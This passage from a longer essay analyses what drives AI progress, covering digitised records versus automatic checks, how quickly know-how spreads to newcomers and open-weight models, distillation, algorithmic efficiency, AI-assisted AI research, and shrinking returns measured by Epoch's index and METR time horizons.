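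The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of the tests, Gemini 3 used their numerical code for colours, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful attempts.

If that explains part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, the models practised on material that developers made, not on digitised human knowledge. Developers can make such material only because a program can tell whether a player has won.

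Some progress may need no larger record. Part of the improvement achieved by a program from the independent researcher Harsidak Singh Banwait seems to have come from one person's understanding of what the model was missing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes how ordinary code first works out which cells form objects, which areas connect and which shapes match, then passes this to an open-weight model. The program scored 16.53 in the foundation's competition, where the games are hidden and each entry runs on one processor for nine hours. An early prize-winner had scored 1.21. In a trial with another model, the model failed one level after 200 to 300 actions when given the grid as numbers, but completed it in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture. This was a single trial, and the foundation denies that perception is what holds models back.

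### Records, checks and customers

The fields where AI has advanced fastest often have extensive records, results that are easy to check automatically, and customers willing to pay. Programming has all three, so we can't tell from its progress which mattered most. Other fields have a different mix of these factors.

| Field | Useful record | Cheap automatic check | Commercial demand | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
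| Programming | Large | Yes | High | Fast |
| Protein shapes | Small but very good | Only for shapes already known | Some | Fast |
| Chess and Go | Large, but AlphaZero didn't use it | Yes | Low | Fast |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None for the private games | Yes | Low, apart from prizes and publicity | Fast |
| Robots that walk or fly | Small | Yes, in simulation | Some | Fast |
| Robots that handle objects | Small | No | High | Slow |
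| Novels | Large | No | Some | Hard to measure |

Commercial demand is not enough to produce fast progress. Many companies would pay for a robot that could fold laundry or stock shelves, but robots that handle objects have improved slowly. Demand is not always necessary either, since AlphaZero was developed with Google's money but had no obvious customers.

Either a record or an automatic check can be enough for an AI to learn a narrow skill. AlphaZero used no record but had a perfect check. AlphaFold 2 had a good record, but confirming its prediction for a new protein could still take months of laboratory work. *ARC-AGI-3* says that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can check their answers exactly. That claim is about language models, so these two specialised programs don't contradict it. Astra's results five months later are harder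 to reconcile with it, unless Astra was trained on similar games.

The cases can't show whether AI could acquire broad abilities without a large record, because every model that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has tested a comparable model that hadn't. They also can't show whether progress in robotics is slowed by a lack of recordings to learn from or by the lack of a way to check results. An accurate simulator would provide both unlimited practice and a way to score it, while a large enough set of recordings might make the simulator unnecessary.

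Comparisons between fields are also biased towards those with automatic checks, because a check makes progress easier to see as well as easier to achieve. If models had become much better at writing novels, no score would show it as clearly as test results show progress in programming. Legal work might help to separate the effect of the written record from the effect of automatic checks, since it has a huge record and many paying clients but nothing like a software test. But any easy and reliable measure of legal skill would itself be a check that developers could train a model against.

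## Are the know-how and the tools open to anyone who pays?

Companies that can copy the same web pages still build very different models, as the spread of scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. If the argument's second and third premises are true, a newcomer with money should be able to close such a gap by copying the leaders' methods and software.

### What is public and what is secret

The tools are largely open to anyone who pays. Most researchers build and train neural networks with PyTorch, which Meta released as free software in 2017, and Google gives away an alternative called JAX. CUDA, which lets programs use Nvidia's chips, is free to download but works only with those chips. The know-how is less consistently open.

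| Ingredient | What anyone can get | What leading developers mostly keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | The transformer and many later refinements | The size and details of their current models |
| Pretraining data | Common Crawl and filtered collections made from it | Which sources they use, in what proportions, and how they filter them |
| Reinforcement learning | Basic algorithms and some medium-sized experiments | Their tasks, their graders and the full-scale recipe |
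| Finished models | Open-weight models, some of them close to the best | The parameters of the best models |
| Experiments | Mostly those that worked | Most of those that failed |

A few groups publish everything needed to repeat a training run. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. But the largest Olmo 3 has only 32 billion parameters, so nobody outside the leading companies knows how well its training method would work for models as large as theirs.

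Failed experiments are probably the biggest gap in the public record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of models. A paper on a finished model describes little beyond that 10%, so a newcomer may have to repeat many of the same mistakes. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI can read everything their rivals publish, but Epoch AI reports that they still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

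Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and how much of the training text came from each source. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. Since 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, has scored AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

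Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several questions and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that of the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Adding new companies can't explain these drops, though the harder questions may have contributed. Developers' earlier publications remain available, but a newcomer now gets less help with current methods than one did in 2020.

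### Does a written design transfer a craft?

Even full disclosure might not be enough. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued from the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

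Countries that had the design still took years to build a bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their version in August 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, first tested a bomb in October 1952. The difficulty of copying a design explains only part of these delays, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, because anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them.

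AI development also takes craft, such as judging which small experiments will predict a large model's behaviour and whether to stop a training run that is going wrong. But its products are much easier to copy than a bomb. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and transfer "by impersonal means", such as computer files. Only the design of a bomb fits that definition, whereas a trained model and the program that trained it are both files. Code behaves nearly the same on any computer with the same chips, and a researcher can often find out within days whether a borrowed method works on a small model.

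Tacit knowledge also spreads when people change jobs, which AI researchers do often. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A rich newcomer can therefore buy this knowledge by hiring the people who have it.

The speed of imitation suggests these differences matter. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. So secrecy and craft seem to delay a well-funded newcomer in AI by months or a few years. If every experienced team broke up, open-weight models would still run, but people might have to relearn how to train better ones.

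### xAI, DeepSeek and Meta

Three companies have tested whether money can buy a place among the leaders. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Epoch AI's margins of error on the scores are several points wide.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute | Score |
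|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 133.1 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Unknown | 147.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146.5 |
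| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | Unknown | 157.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | Unknown | 155.1 |

xAI is the best example for people who think money is enough. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, it raised $12 billion in 2024, and two years after the announcement Grok 4 scored about the same as o3. But xAI did not learn its trade from public papers alone, because its founding team came from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. It also seems to have paid a lot for its result. Grok 4 took more than seven times the estimated compute of GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher.

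DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023, got close to the leaders for far less money. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, though Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. By the end of 2025, V3.2 scored only one point less than Grok 4, with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute.

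DeepSeek has therefore shown that a company can approach the frontier without a frontier-sized budget, but not that it can take the lead that way. Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average, according to Epoch AI.

Meta had far more money than either company. It spent about $39 billion on capital projects in 2024, much of it on data centres and servers. Llama 4, released in April 2025, still disappointed developers, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning its largest version, Behemoth. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. It put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which came within three points of GPT-5.4 Pro.

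Money was clearly not enough for Meta in 2025. Meta's recovery is harder to interpret. The company could afford a second attempt, which supports the idea that enough money eventually works. But that idea can't be tested if every failure is taken to mean that a company hasn't yet spent enough, or for long enough. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that money combined with experienced staff has gotten companies near the frontier within about two years. Three well-known companies are also a poor sample, since firms that spent heavily and failed attract less attention.

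### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models offer a broader test of how quickly know-how spreads. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. An October 2025 estimate of the lag was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the lag to six months. Under that rule, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 would not count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because it scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five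 months earlier. The 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag on computer hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier in simulated attacks on whole networks. The gap had narrowed, since AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not try to get the best results from the open-weight models, so its findings may slightly understate their ability.

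Newer results are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag on hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue, whereas nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

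Open-weight models seem to lag about four to eight months behind the best closed models that have been released. The lag depends on more than the spread of know-how, because the makers of open-weight models often have much less compute, and closed companies don't always release their best models. But it suggests that very few methods stay exclusive for long.

### Learning from another model's answers

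A company trying to catch up with a leading model doesn't have to discover how it was made if it can train on the model's output. The company sends the model many questions and collects the answers, including any visible reasoning. It discards answers that fail a check, then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token. Developers usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. The new model learns useful habits, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, without its developer having to produce them through reinforcement learning.

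This takes very little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, according to Epoch AI. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about one five-thousandth of R1's estimated training compute, though somebody must first pretrain the model that does the learning. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. The one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a very small model can't absorb everything.

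Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI's rough judgement is that distillation can save a company several times its compute, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute as its rivals. Distilled models may also do well on the tests they were trained for and worse elsewhere. The method depends on someone else having built a better model first. It can spread today's abilities to many companies, but they don't learn from it how the original developer achieved those abilities or what to try next.

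### How fast do methods improve?

Keeping the present pace requires inventing new methods as well as copying existing ones. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. If progress is threefold a year, a capability that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year.

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from a factor of about 1.6, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, to a factor of 60, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between roughly 3 and 4, one of them a guess by Amodei. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of 10 from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

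One reason the estimates differ is that they measure different things. The figure of 1.6 holds data and model size fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of better training data, which some researchers think accounts for most of the progress. The figure of 10 includes improvements made after pretraining. MIRI's figure comes from models that reached a level of capability with less compute than any model before them. Many of these came from developers who were catching up and could copy known methods or train on a leading model's answers. The figure is therefore a better measure of how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls than of how quickly developers invent something new.

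The value of algorithmic know-how also seems to depend on scale. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested some of the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a factor of 10. Drawing on other research, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another factor of 10. Together, these gains come to less than a factor of 100 over 11 years, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Much of the gap between the two estimates seems to come from innovations such as the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

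So some of the gain attributed to better ideas appears only when developers also spend more on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, which fits what Patel told Sutskever about the transformer. This need for compute supports the digitisation argument, because money can buy better methods as well as bigger models. But a slowdown in compute would probably also slow the improvement of methods, so neither could be relied on to make up for the other.

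### AI systems that do AI research

In the newest version of the argument, AI systems can find the new methods without relying on people. Researchers develop AI almost entirely on computers, so AI systems can do some of the work, and better systems can do more.

Companies report rapid growth in this kind of work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and outsiders can't check either claim.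 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also reported that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

Outside tests have found more modest results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. For human researchers, each further 1% improvement took roughly $2,500 of labour. METR estimated that agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000. This preliminary result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. In this model, agents quickly use up the easy improvements, and people still have to find the harder ones.

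The overall pace of progress hasn't shown a sustained doubling either. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year, so double the pace would be about 28. But research takes months to reach a released model, and most of the growth in Claude's share of the work is too recent to have had much effect.

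Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any increase in people or compute. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. The remaining term, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

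The estimate of u comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). At that rate, a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another improvement of about 6%, then one of about 3%, and the effect dies away. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, because research also depends on compute for experiments.

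The result depends heavily on how fast methods are improving. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year and research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If it grew 1.6-fold, the threshold would be about 36%. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger, since each new model now seems to help researchers more than the last.

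Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could become very good at work they can check quickly, such as making training code faster, while improving much more slowly at jobs that lack good data. Cunningham and colleagues' condition covers only the abilities that feed back into AI research, so meeting it would not mean that AI was about to match people at everything.

Using AI models to do AI research could also make AI development less open. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their rivals can, and expects this advantage to grow in the next few years. The most valuable research tool would then be a model, and its owner could refuse to sell it.

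## Have the returns on investment been shrinking?

Companies are more likely to keep paying for compute and research if the money they have already spent produced better models. "Return" can mean the improvement in a year, the improvement from a given increase in compute, or the improvement per dollar. These can move in different directions. If spending quadruples every year and models keep improving by the same amount each year, the improvement per dollar falls by three quarters annually.

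### The yearly gains

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of yearly progress. Epoch AI combines many tests because AI models tend to reach the top scores on any one of them within one to three years. The method comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a test of difficulty D as

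score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and values of a together, from every available result. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and at 6 points a year for models without a reasoning stage. On ARC Prize's first puzzle test, where D is 145.4 and a is 0.21, going from 140 to 154 raises the expected score from about 25% to 85%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, D is the same but a is only 0.08, so the same 14 points raise the expected score from 39% to 67%. Someone who follows a single test can therefore badly misjudge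 a year's progress.

The index shows no slowdown up to September 2026. The trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166. An earlier edition gave 167. Epoch re-estimates every score when new results arrive, and a model's score can change by two or three points.

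The improvement has been uneven, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three measures: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizons. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained models most intensively.

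### How long a task can an AI system finish?

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a person. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

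*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold growth a year) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the long-run trend. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on the original set of tasks and 214 minutes on the enlarged set. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's central estimate is 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

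The intervals are this wide because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the measure can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during the rest of the year.

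The horizons also apply mainly to software. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen, partly because models process images poorly. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### A hard test that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from specialists. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

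The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction explains little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

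### GPT-4.5

The yearly gains have been strong, but the gain from one input, pretraining compute, was smaller than the companies had hoped. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic a few days later.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, said its pretraining had used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, 11 points above GPT-4 but 5 below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. It cost $75 per million input tokens. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5 and cost $2 per million. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API that July.

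GPT-4.5 scored two points above the trend for models without a reasoning stage, which gives 135.6 for its release date, though it is also one of the ten models that determine that trend. But developers had found a way to improve models with less training compute. GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 and, by Epoch's estimate, probably took less compute to train. For that one step, the gain per unit of training compute went up. However, some of the compute had moved from training to use, because reasoning models use more compute every time they answer.

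OpenAI hasn't abandoned larger pretraining runs. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning.

### Does a larger model still help?

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere and later co-founded Adaption Labs, made a broader case against scaling in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Researchers can remove many of a network's parameters after training without much harm, which suggests that making models larger is an inefficient way to train them. Better data, synthetic data and extra compute when answering have all improved models without making them larger. She adds that scaling laws predict pretraining loss far better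 than they predict useful skills.

Epoch's scores support her point about small models. Llama 3-8B, released in April 2024 with 8 billion parameters, scored 116. Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier, scored 112 with more than 20 times as many parameters and about five times the training compute. The margins of error overlap, but the larger model's extra size clearly did little to raise its score.

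That comparison mixes the effect of size with the effects of better methods and more text. Comparing models within one of Meta's families separates these effects better, because Meta trained each family's models on about the same amount of text. The gains in this table come from Epoch AI's scores.

| Family | Change in parameters | Increase in compute | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
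|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 to 13 billion | 1.9 times | 7.3 | 27 |
| Llama 2 | 13 to 70 billion | 5.4 times | 8.0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 5 |

In both model families, the second increase in size raised scores less than half as much per tenfold increase in compute as the first. The Chinchilla formula also predicts shrinking gains when the amount of text stays fixed. The exact ratios are unreliable because the margins of error are several points wide, and a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored a point lower than the 13-billion-parameter one.

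Hooker seems right that enlarging a model without changing anything else brings smaller and smaller gains. But the largest model was still the best in both families, and a company that finds a better method can use it on a large model too. Her company is betting on methods other than scale, just as Altman's and Amodei's companies are betting on scale.

### Cheaper answers, more expensive records

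Altman's claim that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year applies to abilities that models already have. The cost of the best results has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the cost of running record-setting models on tests of science, mathematics and software repair rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The price per token generally fell, but better results required much more computation for each answer. On the science test, a large share of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run.

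Both trends can hold at once. Suppose a piece of work cost $1 with last year's best model. At Altman's rate, a customer satisfied with that quality now pays 10 cents. But if frontier costs tripled, a customer who always needs the best model would now pay $3.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord pointed out that, with the exponent Kaplan's team had measured, halving a model's loss takes about a million times as much compute. This isn't comparable with the 49-fold figure for halving the reducible part of the loss, because Kaplan's formula had no irreducible loss. In a later essay, Ord found moderate evidence that AI agents' costs were growing faster than their time horizons. If so, using AI to replace an hour of human work was becoming more expensive.

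One reply is that longer tasks ought to cost more. If an AI system does work for $1 that would cost $10 from a person, and its successor does work for $30 that would cost $600, the cost has risen 30-fold but AI has become cheaper relative to people. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post by Anders Cairns Woodruff arguing that AI's improvements haven't come from it becoming less affordable. Ord had already adjusted for task length, so anyone making this reply also needs to dispute his measurements.

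A newer release suggests that the best results don't always cost more. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. But other leading models remain expensive. Nine days after the launch, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks.

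Developers' spending is easier to compare with the yearly gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year. If its models gain 14 points a year, like the frontier as a whole, each point costs nearly $3 billion, about four times as much as a year earlier. This overstates the cost of progress, because some of the compute serves paying customers. Still, the gain per dollar has almost certainly fallen. Whether the spending is a bad investment depends on how much customers will pay for another point.

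### High scores and unfinished work

Marcus argues that scaling has not fixed deep learning's most important fault, its unreliability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) he wrote that these systems were still too unreliable for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and he took the 2024 reports about Orion as confirmation that returns were diminishing. On this view, a model may set records and still be of little use to an employer who has to check everything it does.

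METR's data partly supports him. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the length of task a model should complete four times out of five. These are METR's central estimates, as Metavert reports them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

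If a model made errors at a constant rate, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula, its 80% horizon would be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

of its 50% horizon. That would be almost four hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's estimate is barely more than one. Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold.

Measurement error explains some of this. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), uncertainty about how long tasks take people probably makes the 50% horizon of the best models too long and the 80% horizon too short. METR's tentative corrections would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 84 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. METR also says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. Reliability has therefore improved a great deal, contrary to the strongest reading of Marcus,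 but the 50% horizon overstates how much work a model can do unsupervised.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had made little progress that year on real research tasks from the company's own work, although their scores on other tests kept rising. If he is right, part of the yearly gain doesn't carry over to the work that matters most for speeding up AI research.

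One possible explanation is that such tasks are still far too difficult for the models. On a test with a slope of 0.21, a model 30 points below the test's difficulty should score 0.2%. After a year's ordinary gain of 14 points, its successor would be 16 points below and should score about 3%. On a set of 20 tasks, both models might score zero. This can't explain a flat score on tasks that models already solve fairly often.

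Other tests of real work show faster progress, from a low level. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Those two models are less than five points apart on Epoch's index, so a modest gain in capability nearly doubled the share of acceptable projects. Better supporting software also contributed to the increase since 2025.

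Epoch also tested models on its own employees' tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can earn about two thirds of the marks and still leave a person with most of the responsibility for the job.

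### What steady progress requires

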